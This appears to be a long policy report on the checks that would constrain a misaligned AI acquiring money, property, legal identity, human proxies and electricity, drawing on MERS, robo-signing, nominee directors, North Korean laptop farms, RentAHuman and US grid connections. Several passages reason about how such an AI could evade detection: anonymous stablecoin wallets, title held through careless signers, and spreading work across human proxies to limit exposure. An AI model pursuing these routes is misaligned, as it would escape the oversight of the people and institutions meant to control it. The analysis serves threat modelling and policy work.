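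Most agents that pay in crypto use stablecoins, tokens whose issuer promises to redeem them for ordinary money, usually a dollar each. To pay the mill in stablecoins, the agent would sign an instruction with its key. The computers that maintain the blockchain, the shared record of who holds what, would then move 300 tokens from the bakery's address to the mill's. The payment settles in seconds or minutes, without passing through a bank that could refuse it.

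The mill still has to pay its workers and taxes in dollars. It can get dollars by selling the tokens through an exchange or redeeming them with the issuer, but regulated exchanges and issuers check their customers' identities. Criminals face the same problem. ProPublica describes how scammers move stolen money across borders as crypto and later turn it back into ordinary currency. They need bank accounts to do this, and the demand is strong enough that an international black market now rents accounts to them.

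Issuers can also freeze or destroy tokens already in a wallet. On Stellar, a blockchain network, an issuer can set up a token so that it can later destroy units held by others. According to Stellar's documentation, issuers may use this power to recover the proceeds of fraud or to comply with regulators. The issuers of the largest dollar stablecoins, USDC and Tether's USDT, can freeze individual addresses. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires the issuers it licenses to be able to freeze or seize tokens when lawfully ordered to.

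An AI agent can open a stablecoin wallet without anyone's permission, but the stablecoin's issuer could make the tokens in it worthless within minutes if it learned that the address belonged to a misaligned AI. The AI could avoid this by holding a cryptocurrency that has no issuer, but it would then be exposed to swings in price.

Even then, courts can still reach the money. No company promises to redeem ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Yet in May 2026 lawyers were arguing in a New York federal court over $71 million of frozen ether from a theft, which one side described as a fraud. Nijkerk reports that victims of North Korean terrorism wanted to seize the money, and that a restraining notice was blocking its release.

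Customers and suppliers can also require a company to identify itself. A business customer usually needs an invoice that its accountant and the tax office will accept, and a landlord wants a tenant it can sue if necessary. Suppliers will ask for a company name and a tax number however they are paid, so a lawful AI-run company gains little from an anonymous wallet.

A few suppliers do not check who their customers are. *Fight for Web4*, an article in the crypto newsletter Bankless, reports that one of them, Conway Cloud, rents out servers and AI models for stablecoins with no account or identity check. The people behind Conway Cloud also publish a template for an agent called the Automaton. The agent monitors its wallet balance, spends less when it is low and stops running when it reaches zero, so it has to earn money to keep running. It can buy computing power without a person opening an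 account for it.

Of everything ClawBank, Meow and their rivals offer, this comes closest to what a misaligned AI would want. But the seller still has to get its servers from a data centre, which probably knows the seller's name and wants to be paid in dollars. The identity check now applies to the seller instead of the buyer. Officials who wanted buyers to be identified again would have to act against the seller or its suppliers, since the buyer has given no name.

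An AI system with a few thousand dollars in a crypto wallet could rent servers for a while, but to expand its own hardware it would have to buy chips in bulk and sign contracts for land and electricity. Sellers at that scale rarely deal with unknown buyers who offer only a blockchain address.

### Payment standards for agents

An agent that can pay still needs a way to find out the price and send the money without filling in a form designed for people. The x402 protocol provides one. It is named after 402, the "Payment Required" status code that the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used.

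Say an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent. It requests the page from a website, and the site replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay. The agent signs a payment from its wallet and resends the request with the signed payment attached. The site, or a service working for it, checks the signature and puts the payment through on the blockchain. The agent receives the forecast without opening an account or giving a name.

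In April 2026, Coinbase, Cloudflare and Stripe were forming a non-profit foundation to govern the x402 standard, and 20 other companies were joining as members, including Microsoft, Google and American Express. Bloomberg's *Coinbase, Cloudflare, Stripe Push to Shape Future of AI Money* (2026) also reports that at least one other standard was competing with x402.

The list of members is better evidence of interest than of use. Bankless, which is generally friendly to crypto, calls activity on x402 "both inflated and growing steadily". Activity is easy to inflate because one person can own both the paying and the receiving wallet and send the same cent back and forth all day, and a count of transactions would include every transfer. Any headline figure for payments by AI agents therefore needs an estimate of how many had a real buyer and a real seller, and no reliable count of such payments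 seems to exist yet.

The same weakness could affect lending. Bank of Bots, an American start-up, rates AI agents' creditworthiness by their wallets' payment history, including the volume of payments and the variety of counterparties. It claims to have made the world's first loan to an AI agent. The Paypers' *Bank of Bots rolls out financial infrastructure for AI agents* reports that the agent applied for the loan, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received stablecoins directly, while its human operator completed the identity check. If the agent spent the money and stopped running, the lender would presumably have to pursue the operator for repayment.

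Card networks have started with merchants. Many online shops block automated visitors because bots steal card numbers and buy up concert tickets. In October 2025, Visa and Cloudflare launched the Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets a shop verify that a request comes from an approved AI shopping agent, according to the news site Forkast. Mastercard has its own product and refers interested companies to their Mastercard representative.

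The card schemes let approved agents shop where other software would be turned away, but they may also create a new obstacle. If many shops came to require approval, an unapproved agent might be unable to buy flour even with plenty of money and a valid card. Nijkerk reports that Cloudflare's strategy chief, Stephanie Cohen, wants websites to identify bots, verify who they are and then decide whether to admit, block or charge them. No law requires shops to do this. A card network could start approving agents more freely, or stop approving them, as quickly as JPMorgan could change its own policy.

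## Property title and the US mortgage registry MERS

An AI-run bakery can buy flour with a quick payment, but to buy its building it would also need title, a legal claim that a public registry records and that courts and police enforce. If a stranger moved in and changed the locks, the owner could show a judge the deed, and a sheriff's deputy would remove the stranger. An AI system with robots might guard a building by force, but if it lacked title, the deputy would act against it.

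Software cannot hold title because it is not a legal person, but a company run by software can. US county offices that record deeds mostly check the form of the deed and collect a fee. They don't check who makes the buyer's decisions.

County records in the United States give public notice of claims on property and help settle which claim comes first, but they do not guarantee that the person listed is the owner. If a lender fails to record its claim on a house, that claim can rank behind one recorded by a later lender, so lenders had a strong reason to keep the public record up to date. In the 1990s they found a way to file much less often, by putting the name of one company, MERS, on millions of loans.

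### One name at the county office

An American home loan has two main documents. In the promissory note, the borrower promises to repay the money. The mortgage gives the lender a claim on the house, so the lender can foreclose (force a sale) if the borrower stops paying. The holder of that claim is called the mortgagee.

Lenders often sell their loans, and by the 1990s they were selling them in bulk to trusts that passed the income on to investors. A loan might be sold several times before it reached a trust. Each buyer usually got a signed assignment of the mortgage and filed it with the county. Peterson (2010), in *Written Testimony of Christopher L. Peterson*, puts the typical fee for recording a mortgage at about $35. Some counties took more than a year to record an assignment, according to Arnold (2010), in *Remarks of R.K. Arnold*, his Senate testimony as head of MERSCORP.

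The mortgage industry set up MERSCORP, which runs a national database of loans. The name of its subsidiary, Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, Inc. (MERS), appears in the county records.

Suppose a family in Ohio borrows $200,000 from a local lender. Their mortgage names MERS as mortgagee, acting "solely as nominee" for the lender and for whoever later takes the lender's place. A nominee holds legal title for someone else's benefit. The lender files the mortgage with the county, which lists MERS in its index, and enters the loan in the MERS database under an 18-digit number.

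Two months later the lender sells the loan to a bank. It endorses the note, like a cheque, and sends it to a custodian that keeps it for the bank. The lender and the bank then confirm the sale in the database. Neither files anything with the county, because the county's records still list MERS as the mortgagee, and MERS now acts for the bank. The bank can sell the loan to a trust in the same way, and MERS will remain the mortgagee on record. When the family repays the loan, somebody signs a release in the name of MERS, and the county records that the claim has ended.

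MERS charged $6.95 to register a loan, plus small fees when members sold the right to collect the payments. Two county filings at $35 each would have cost $70. Lenders had registered about 66 million loans by 2010, so if each loan avoided just one county filing, counties missed out on about $2.3 billion in fees. This is a rough estimate because filing fees vary widely.

Peterson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told Congress that MERS was a shell company created to avoid county recording fees. Arnold answered that nobody owes a fee for a document that is no longer necessary, and that borrowers would have ended up paying the fees anyway. Counties later sued for the money, mostly without success.

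The loss of public information is a stronger objection. Under the old system, a buyer that did not record its purchase risked losing its claim to someone who did. The database had no comparable penalty for leaving out a transfer. Asked in a 2009 deposition whether members had to enter every transfer, Arnold replied, "It's not so much that we expect it." He made a fair point when he told the Senate that land records had never reliably shown the true owners, but a homeowner who wanted to know who owned her loan now depended on a private database whose members could leave that field blank.

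### Officers who worked for other firms

MERS still needed people to sign the releases, assignments and foreclosure papers for about 31 million active loans, roughly half the home loans in the country by Arnold's count. MERSCORP had about 50 employees, and Hewlett-Packard ran the database with another 150. According to Peterson, MERS itself, the company named in the county land records, had no employees.

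MERS used its members' employees as its officers. A lender typed the names of its staff into a web page, which produced a corporate resolution appointing them "certifying officers" of MERS. Each became a vice president or assistant secretary of MERS, which had never paid them. Peterson counted about 20,000 of these officers, including paralegals and customer service staff. *Will MERS Exam Be a Whitewash?* (2010), a post on the finance blog Naked Capitalism, reports that Arnold told senators there were more than 20,000.

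There were 20,000 officers, one for every 1,550 active loans. MERSCORP's own 50 staff could not have done the work, because each would have had to look after 620,000 loans.

Arnold defended the arrangement by pointing out that Delaware law requires a corporation to have officers but doesn't require them to be employees. He added that the same people would have signed for the lender if MERS had not existed. That is probably right, and it means MERS reduced filings more than labour. But an assignment from MERS to a lender now looked like an agreement between two companies, even though one of the lender's employees had signed it for MERS and MERS itself had usually exercised no judgment.

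MERS's controls on its certifying officers were loose for years. It learned only in 2009 that some of them lacked authority to sign for their own employers. It then required every certifying officer to also be an officer of the member firm, and introduced an online test.

### A signature a minute

In many states a lender must go to court to foreclose. It usually proves its case with an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone who knows who holds the note and how much the borrower owes. When millions of borrowers defaulted after the housing crash, lenders needed enormous numbers of these statements.

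Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In depositions taken by homeowners' lawyers, he said he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month and admitted that he did not personally check the facts he was swearing to. At that rate, with about 168 working hours in a month, he had about one minute for each document. The press called people like him robo-signers. Shelby (2010), in *Statement of Senator Richard C. Shelby*, told the Senate Banking Committee that there appeared to be thousands of them, all swearing to "personal knowledge" of the cases.

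Employees at DocX, a Georgia firm that prepared mortgage papers for lenders, signed one another's names on documents. The firm's former president pleaded guilty in 2012 over a scheme that produced more than a million fraudulent documents between 2003 and 2009. County offices accepted them throughout that period because they looked right.

The law required a human who knew the facts throughout, but the human signatures the courts received had stopped showing that the signer knew them long before anyone proposed abolishing the signature. A program that compared each affidavit with the loan file would have been a better check than Stephan.

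Once the depositions became public, companies quickly began treating the personal-knowledge rule as binding again. GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and Bank of America stopped foreclosure sales nationwide the next month. MERS suspended the certifying officers it identified as robo-signers until they had retrained and passed its test again. No legislature had to act, because the rule had been in force all along.

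In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the firms that collect payments and handle defaults, agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of the value was relief for borrowers who still had their homes, and about $1.5 billion went to people who had lost theirs. The servicers also agreed that affidavits had to be signed by an individual with personal knowledge, and by hand unless the court allowed electronic filing. Signature stamps and other mechanical signatures were prohibited. These rules would have barred a program from signing, even if it was as accurate as a careful clerk.

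The settlement did not resolve the states' claims against MERS, whose legal position was already before the courts.

### Agent or owner

Judges disagreed about what MERS was. Peterson thought it faced a legal problem whether it was the lender's agent or the mortgagee. If it was only an agent, the recording laws gave it no clear right to list itself as mortgagee. If it was the mortgagee, one company held the mortgage while another held the note, and the US Supreme Court had said in 1872 that a mortgage assigned without its note is worthless. Arnold replied that borrowers had agreed to the arrangement when they signed, and that an agent can hold a mortgage for whoever owns the note without separating the two.

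In a Kansas case, a bank foreclosed on a house without telling MERS, which was listed as nominee on a second mortgage. The state's supreme court refused in 2009 to reopen the case, so the lender behind MERS lost its claim. The court compared the parties' accounts of what a nominee is to blind men's descriptions of an elephant. A year later, a federal court in Missouri reached nearly the opposite result, holding that a failure to notify MERS had violated MERS's constitutional right to due process.

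MERS won in several other states. A Florida appeals court held that it could assign a mortgage to the foreclosing company, and a federal court in Arizona found nothing fraudulent in the system. Minnesota's legislature amended the recording law in 2004 to let nominees file assignments and releases, which approved an existing practice, since lenders had already been using MERS there for years. The state's supreme court relied on that law when it ruled for MERS in 2009.

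Maine's highest court, by contrast, held in 2010 that MERS was not a mortgagee because it had no right to the debt. In 2014, in a case about a 2006 loan, it ruled that the wording of the standard mortgage gave MERS only the right to record the document, so MERS could assign nothing more than that to a bank. A bank in the same position would need an assignment from the original lender, which was hard to get if the lender had gone out of business in the crash.

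Existing property titles can depend on whether a court applies its ruling to past foreclosures, as two Massachusetts decisions show. In January 2011 the state's highest court upheld the cancellation of two foreclosures from 2007 because the banks could not prove that they had held the mortgages at the time. MERS was not at issue, but the missing assignments were the kind of paperwork that the industry had come to neglect. The court refused the banks' request to apply the ruling only to future cases. In 2012, in a case that did involve MERS, the same court decided that anyone foreclosing must hold the note or act for its holder. It applied this rule only to future foreclosures, because applying it to past ones could have cast doubt on many people's titles.

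A court can enforce a neglected requirement years later and undo what people did without meeting it. It may decline to if too many people have come to rely on the shortcut. A legal shortcut therefore becomes safer as more people use it, which gives an industry a reason to spread it before anyone objects.

### What the regulators left in place

Federal regulators examined MERS in the winter of 2010–11. On 13 April 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced action against eight mortgage servicers, as well as MERSCORP and the parent company of DocX (listed in OCC 2011). OCC's *Consent Order* (2011), which four other agencies joined, found that MERS and MERSCORP had failed to exercise proper oversight or to spend enough on staff, training and legal work. The two companies neither admitted nor denied these findings.

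The order gave MERS 60 days to submit a plan for training its certifying officers, tracking who they were and what they signed, and making it easy for others to check whether a particular person had authority. It did not require MERS to employ the officers. American Banker's *A win for embattled MERS and the banks that use it* quotes a lawyer for the banks who thought the order had "in effect, validated" the company's procedures. That was a partisan reading, but later events support it. The OCC's *Order Terminating the April 13, 2011 Consent Order* released the companies in January 2018 because they had complied in full.

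MERS also changed its rules in 2011 so members could no longer foreclose in its name. A lender must now obtain an assignment from MERS and file it with the county before foreclosing. Loans that go into default therefore again require the filing that MERS was designed to avoid, and a homeowner may contest it. Far more loans are repaid, and lenders can still buy and sell those without filing anything. MERS still appears as mortgagee in county records across the country.

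Lenders needed very few people's consent to adopt MERS. Peterson stresses that no state legislature or appellate court had approved it at the time, and he thinks the industry should have asked for public reform of the county recording systems. MERS spread through private contracts to about half the mortgage market in little more than a decade. Undoing part of it took lawsuits in many states, a federal examination and a financial crisis that gave millions of homeowners a reason to look at their paperwork.

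If an AI system acquired buildings through a company with careless human signers, its title might also go unchallenged for a long time. The title would be weakest if someone with a competing claim went to court, but by then a misaligned AI might no longer need the buildings.

### Automated registration in England and Wales

MERS reduced the number of documents county recorders received but did not change the work itself. HM Land Registry, which keeps the register of property in England and Wales, is automating the work a recorder does. Its decisions have greater consequences than an American county's because the state guarantees the register and generally has to compensate people who lose money because of a mistake in it.

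The register holds more than 27 million titles. HM Land Registry's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) reports 7,193 employees and 4.6 million applications to change the register or create a new title. A year earlier, more than 4,500 staff were caseworkers, according to the agency's *Performance report*. If they handled every application between them, each would complete about 1,000 a year, or four or five per working day, which is the number of documents Stephan signed in five minutes.

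Software already answers 90% of HM Land Registry's 22.7 million requests for official copies and searches, but these requests don't change the register. Changes are harder to automate. The registry's *How we're modernising our digital services to deliver faster land registration* (2025) says that several simple types of change are now fully automated, such as removing a dead owner's name. It also says that the registry automated an additional 30,000 applications to register charges, which are mostly mortgages, in one year. Those applications are less than 1% of a year's changes, though other automated types would raise the share.

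Software can already make the simplest changes to the property record that English courts enforce. The registry delegates these changes but remains responsible for the entries.

The registry uses AI more freely to read old documents. It is collecting records of local restrictions on land, such as tree preservation orders, from hundreds of councils. In the London borough of Newham, four people with an AI tool finished the job in four weeks. The estimate without the tool was 20 people for three months. For decisions about ownership, AI so far helps caseworkers find the right passage in the registry's guidance, and according to the annual report, expert human judgment still protects the register.

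The Land Registry plans to automate residential mortgage applications in 2026/27, according to Legal Futures' *Land Registry eyes “step-change in automation” with digital remortgage*. Solicitor News' *Land Registry pledges near instant property updates through full automation by 2035* reports that by 2035 the registry wants software to handle almost all simple changes and staff to spend nearly all their time on complex ones. The registry has also begun accepting deeds with qualified electronic signatures, which need a signer but no witness.

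Fraud is a good reason to register property slowly. In April 2025 a court sentenced a man to ten years in prison for 76 fraud and identity offences, some involving property. After a call to the registry's fraud line about suspicious activity at several addresses, its investigators had connected him and others to 29 applications across London and the South East, and cancelled the fraudulent ones. Software that checked each application separately might have found nothing wrong with any of them.

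If the automated system proved unreliable, the registry could send its applications back to caseworkers with an internal instruction, but the caseworkers would need time to catch up. In 2023 some applications had been waiting for nearly 20 months. The registry took until March 2026 to bring that wait below nine months, even though it already had thousands of trained caseworkers and had more than 1,400 people on its training programmes in the final year. A registry that had stopped training people to handle simple changes would probably take longer.

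## People who act as legal stand-ins for others

MERS needed about 20,000 people to sign its papers because it had millions of mortgages to release and assign. An actor that only needs a name on a company register or a payroll needs far fewer. Nobody has yet documented a misaligned AI running a network of human proxies, so the best evidence comes from people and governments with other reasons to hide, such as tax evaders and the North Korean state.

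### Directors in name only

Nominee directors lend their names to company boards, and much of their work is lawful and routine. A foreign firm may need a director who lives in the country, or a buyer may want to set up a company without alerting competitors. The World Bank's *Signatures for Sale* (2022) also describes arrangements whose main purpose is to hide the beneficial owner, and it lists nominees among the most common ways to do this.

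One person can be a nominee director of hundreds of companies, because the job may involve almost no work. In 2012 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), the Guardian and the BBC identified 28 nominee directors who fronted for more than 21,500 companies, an average of nearly 770 each, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Secrecy for Sale* (2012). Official records showed one British woman controlling more than 1,200 companies and her business partner as a director of at least 1,100 others, according to a Guardian report quoted in *The 38-Year-Old Woman Who Controls More Than 1,200 Companies* (2012), by the American radio station KUNC. A later study by the data firm Moody's Analytics found one person with 5,751 roles at 2,883 entities, Fortune (2024) reported.

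The service was also cheap, with fees starting at $90, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Faux corporate directors stand in for fraudsters, despots and spies*. At that price, 1,200 companies would bring in $108,000 before any agency took its share. According to ICIJ, one firm in Panama promised clients that its directors would be "completely ignorant" of what the company was doing. ICIJ also notes that the service is not in itself illegal.

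Governments have tried to stop the abuse before. The roughly 600 inhabitants of Sark, an island in the English Channel, at one point held 15,000 directorships between them, according to the compliance consultancy Comsure. One islander was a director of an Irish company that Saddam Hussein's government used to cheat a United Nations aid programme. The practice on Sark ended in the late 1990s, but most of the sham directors the journalists found in 2012 were British.

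British law still sets no limit on how many directorships a person may hold. Company Record's *The UK's Missing Director Cap* explains that directors must use reasonable care, skill and diligence, but that holding 50 posts is not in itself a breach. A director who asks no questions may well break that duty. The company could sue, but its hidden owner wanted such a director, and a liquidator is usually appointed only after the company has failed.

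### The UK's identity check

Since 18 November 2025, people have had to verify their identity before becoming a director of a UK company. Companies House (2025), the government's company registrar, gave existing directors twelve months to comply. The rule also covers "people with significant control", broadly anyone who owns or controls more than a quarter of a company. More than a million people verified during an earlier voluntary period.

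*Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that 55% of directors and 42% of people with significant control had given the registrar their verified identity by the end of June 2026. The deadline for existing directors was 17 November. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* reports that the registrar had issued about 4.5 million personal codes when only 47% of directors had included theirs in a filing. Many people had apparently passed the identity check but not yet filed their code, which probably explains some of the shortfall.

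A person verifies their identity only once but must submit the code separately for each company, as the law firm Harrison Drury's *Six months into Companies House identity verification process* explains. A nominee with 1,200 companies would face one identity check and 1,200 filings. These requirements should discourage invented directors (Moody's found thousands of directors recorded as under five years old) and help an investigator find all the companies that use the same nominee.

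The check does not establish who makes the company's decisions. A real person who lends their name would pass it, as they would a bank's identity check. The same person could also claim to own the company, though a false claim would be an offence. So one human could still be enough for a hidden AI system to run a British company.

Parliament passed the law requiring the check in 2023, three years before the deadline for existing directors. The US Treasury took only nineteen days to exempt American companies from its ownership register.

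### Christina Chapman and the North Korean workers

Unlike nominee directors, who mostly hide owners, Christina Chapman hid employees. She had been living in a Minnesota trailer without running water and had tried to retrain as a programmer, according to *North Korean ‘Laptop Farm’ Scams Target American Companies*, an episode of AARP's podcast about fraud. In 2020 a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn and asked her to "be the U.S. face" of a company, WYSU (2025) reports.

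The company's workers were North Koreans, whom US sanctions barred from taking American jobs. From October 2020 to October 2023, Chapman helped them work remotely for American firms under the names of real US citizens. They earned more than $17.1 million, according to the Justice Department's *Arizona Woman Pleads Guilty in Fraud Scheme That Illegally Generated $17 Million*. She kept the employers' laptops at her home, by then in Arizona, and passed on wages.

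On 24 July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) lists 309 American employers, two foreign ones and 68 stolen identities, while the earlier plea announcement put the identities at more than 70. The people whose identities were stolen had never agreed to be proxies, and they suffered as a result of the theft. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that one person could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number.

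Chapman charged $176,850 over the three years, or about $59,000 a year and roughly 1% of what the workers earned. She eventually hired two assistants, and from one house the three of them gave the workers a presence at more than 300 companies.

The scheme came to light when one employer, reviewing its hiring, noticed discrepancies in a worker's addresses and complained to the FBI. Investigators found that many companies were sending equipment to the same house. When agents searched it in October 2023, they seized more than 90 laptops, each with a note naming the employer and the stolen identity. The FBI could use these notes to identify the other companies without a confession from Chapman.

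A second case involved more helpers but fewer employers. In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced sentences of 108 months for Kejia Wang and 92 months for Zhenxing Wang. From about 2021 to October 2024, they and others placed workers at more than 100 companies and raised over $5 million for North Korea. Six people in the United States received nearly $700,000, about 14% of that sum. The Wangs also set up companies with bank accounts, which may be why their help cost so much more than Chapman's.

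The reporter Robert McMillan told AARP that some of the North Koreans were good at their jobs and kept them for years. These workers had the skills to write the software but could not lawfully be on the payroll. An AI system able to do the same remote work would face a similar legal obstacle and might also look for a person to act as its legal stand-in.

Before the pandemic, American employers had to examine a new employee's documents in person. The federal government relaxed that requirement just as remote work took off. Companies can bring back in-person checks without a new law. One manager who had unknowingly employed a North Korean told McMillan that he now has lunch with everyone he hires.

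### Errands for AI agents

In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman let AI agents hire people directly. An agent or a person posts a task and a price, and people apply. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that can hire people this way gains all their physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and meeting others face to face.

The site quickly attracted a lot of publicity. Its founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims it reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue in its first two weeks, according to *RentAHuman*, a page run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that by July the platform was claiming more than 776,000 sign-ups.

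*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) found only 303 active task listings on 20 February, about one for every 1,800 of the 539,000 workers advertised on the site's homepage. Only 99 of the listings had arrived through channels built for software, and a person with a script could have posted some of those. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) describes a search on 31 May that returned 980 listings from the site. The number had roughly tripled, if the two searches are comparable, though a listing doesn't show that anyone did the work.

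A researcher who downloaded RentAHuman's data in February found no bookings on any profile, and more than 400,000 duplicates among 500,000 profiles. These findings come from an investigation by the German newspaper Die Zeit, as retold in Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). Artificial Studio sells software and ends its account with an advertisement for its own tools, so the details deserve some caution. They do fit Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), whose reporter earned nothing.

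Artificial Studio also reports that workers could pay $10 a month for "verification", which was supposed to show them to agents more often. If Liteplo's $20,000 a month came entirely from that fee, 2,000 people were paying it even though there were hardly any jobs.

Some work took place later. In March an agent supposedly hired a man in Mexico to return a captured lobster to the sea. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *A apărut platforma unde roboții angajează oameni*, human operators supervised the errand, and the man said he was never paid for two days' work. The most common tasks were stunts in which people held up signs saying that an AI had hired them. No reliable count of completed jobs exists, but the known cases look more like advertising than a labour market.

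Most of these errands would help with AI systems' physical dependence on humans, since a camera on wheels could do many of them. One early request was for something closer to a legal stand-in. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* mentions an agent's request for someone to collect a registered package from a post office, where a clerk would normally ask for a signature.

An AI agent may not need a special website to recruit people. Mona found its baristas on LinkedIn and Indeed, and the North Koreans' recruiter found Chapman on LinkedIn.

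### The risks of relying on a stand-in

With Chapman's help, the North Korean workers needed only one person willing to break the law, instead of a willing employer for each worker. Their 309 employers did not notice. A proxy lets people depend on a few others instead of many, and those few can be replaced. US authorities announced searches of 29 other laptop farms in June 2025, twenty months after the search of Chapman's house, so losing her had evidently not ended the scheme.

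Each proxy can still refuse to continue. Public radio journalists bought an offshore company for a story that KUNC published, and the company's directors quit when the journalists asked to meet them. Chapman wrote that she wanted to stop because she could go to federal prison, but she carried on for the money.

A proxy can also steal. The workers' wages went through Chapman's own accounts, and a North Korean who is working illegally cannot sue for missing pay. The court made her forfeit $284,555.92 due to go to the workers. She could presumably have kept that money from them if she had been willing to lose the job.

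The main risk of hiring proxies is that one of them will talk. After news of Chapman's indictment in May 2024, people who had taken similar jobs began calling the FBI to report that they might be part of a fraud. Telling proxies little limits what they can reveal. Jack Blum, a lawyer who investigated money laundering for decades, told the Miami Herald that nominee directors could not reveal the real owner even under torture, because they did not know. But Chapman knew little about the people she worked for, and the laptops on her shelves still exposed the scheme.

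Using fewer proxies reduces the chance that one will inform but increases the damage if it happens. Suppose an AI system needs 300 jobs or directorships, and each proxy independently has a 5% chance of going to the authorities in a given year. If one proxy holds all 300, there is a 95% chance that nobody informs and a 5% chance that the system loses everything. If 30 proxies hold ten each, the chance that nobody informs is

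0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21,

or about 21%. The average loss is 15 positions a year in both cases, provided that investigators cannot get from one proxy to the next. They often can. In the Wang case, agents searched eight locations in three states in the same month.

### A principal without a country

North Korea may be a poor guide to what an AI system could do. It has territory where American police cannot make arrests, and eight people indicted in the Wang case are still at large. It also has prisons and agents abroad, so a proxy who knew where the money came from might be afraid to steal it. A misaligned AI would have no territory and, at least at first, nobody to enforce its threats.

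Fear cannot explain why most of these people started helping, though. Joe Hooper, an FBI agent on the case, said that Chapman had some sense that the workers were in China but did not know they were North Korean. He thought she looked the other way because she wanted a steady pay cheque. The nominee directors often did not know whom they were working for either. Kejia Wang is a partial exception, since he travelled to China twice in 2023 and met a former classmate he knew was North Korean. But he was also well paid. An AI system with enough money could probably have recruited most of the others.

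Having a home country matters more after a proxy is arrested. When the FBI emptied Chapman's house, the workers were still free to look for another host. An AI system running on servers rented in a proxy's name could lose the servers along with the proxy. Copies elsewhere would help it survive, but each would need a computer in some country, where somebody could switch it off.

An AI system would also need a way to stop its proxies from cheating. For small errands, a platform can hold the payment until the work is done, as RentAHuman says it does. That would not work for a valuable asset held in a proxy's name for years. The true owner of a lawful company can ask a court to enforce its agreement with a nominee, but a misaligned AI could not do so without exposing itself. A proxy paid a 1% fee to hold a $50 million building for the AI would get $500,000 by staying loyal, but could try to sell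 the building for $50 million. Dividing the building among a hundred proxies would reduce what each could steal, but any one of them could report the arrangement.

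## Grid connections and permits for data centres

A human proxy might hold the deed to a data centre for an AI system, but the data centre would also need more electricity than anyone could draw unnoticed. A single large AI site can need a gigawatt or more, and one gigawatt could supply 750,000 American homes, according to Fortune (2026). To get that much power, a developer needs the consent of a utility, a grid operator and several public offices, as well as transformers and power lines that may not exist yet.

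### From application to first power

A developer that wants 300 megawatts for a new data centre applies to the local utility, usually with a fee, a deposit and evidence that it controls the site. The utility often then deals with the regional grid operator on the developer's behalf. This is the usual arrangement at PJM, the operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, according to *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power transmission. The application is purely a matter of consent, since the utility can reject it before anyone has examined the power lines.

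Engineers model the grid with the data centre connected. They test whether a line would overload or the voltage would sag if another line failed on a hot afternoon. A rule requires the study, but the result depends on the equipment. If the data centre needs 300 megawatts and the nearest line can safely carry only 200 more, official approval cannot supply the other 100.

If the grid needs upgrades, somebody has to decide who pays for them. That decision is entirely institutional, and the sums are large enough to cause disputes. Buckeye, an Ohio electricity cooperative, told FERC that about 10 gigawatts of growth in the Virginia utility Dominion's area, mostly from data centres, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM. At that rate, the 300-megawatt site would account for $360 million, which either the developer or other customers would have to pay.

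The developer and the utility next sign an agreement that sets the payments, the financial security and the date of service. Officers who can bind each company must also consent to it. Construction is mostly physical work, but crews need land rights and local permits before they can build the substation, string the lines and install the transformers. In the last step, energization, a utility engineer checks the protective equipment and closes a switch.

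A utility can cut off a data centre's power even after connecting it to the grid. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across the central plains, requires large loads to give the transmission operator a way to disconnect them remotely. A misaligned AI running in such a data centre would depend on the operator's willingness to keep it connected for as long as it used the grid.

The average wait for a grid connection exceeds four years in the main US markets and reaches seven in Northern Virginia, according to the property firm JLL, quoted in Spencer Ogden's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?* Builders can finish the data centre itself in 18 to 24 months. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* puts the median wait for power plants at 55 months in 2023, up from less than 20 in 2005. Fortune reports a median of five years from request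 to operation for plants that began operating in 2025.

These totals include both the wait for permission and the wait for equipment. A large transformer takes an average of 128 weeks (about two and a half years) to arrive, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The trade magazine Electrical Contractor gives a range of two to four years. New transmission lines commonly take five to ten years or more to plan, permit and build, according to an industry report summarised in T&D World's *Grid Planning Gaps Reveal Bottlenecks That Transmission Planners Must Address*.

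In July 2026, PJM's auction for power-plant capacity fell 6,831 megawatts short of what the region needs for reliability, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. That is roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and faster approvals alone would not produce it. Works in Progress argues that America has enough electricity for its data centres and that connecting them is the slow part, which may be true of some regions.

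The cause of the delay may matter little to a developer. *The New Large-Load Compact*, a commentary in Power magazine by the engineer Obikwelu, points out that a wait of several years can have the same effect as a refusal, even if the utility never rejects the request.

### The Texas pause

Most of Texas has its own grid, run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) and supervised by the state's Public Utility Commission. At the end of 2024, large customers were asking ERCOT to connect 63 gigawatts of demand, according to *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026). By June 2026 the requests had grown to 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90% of that was for data centres.

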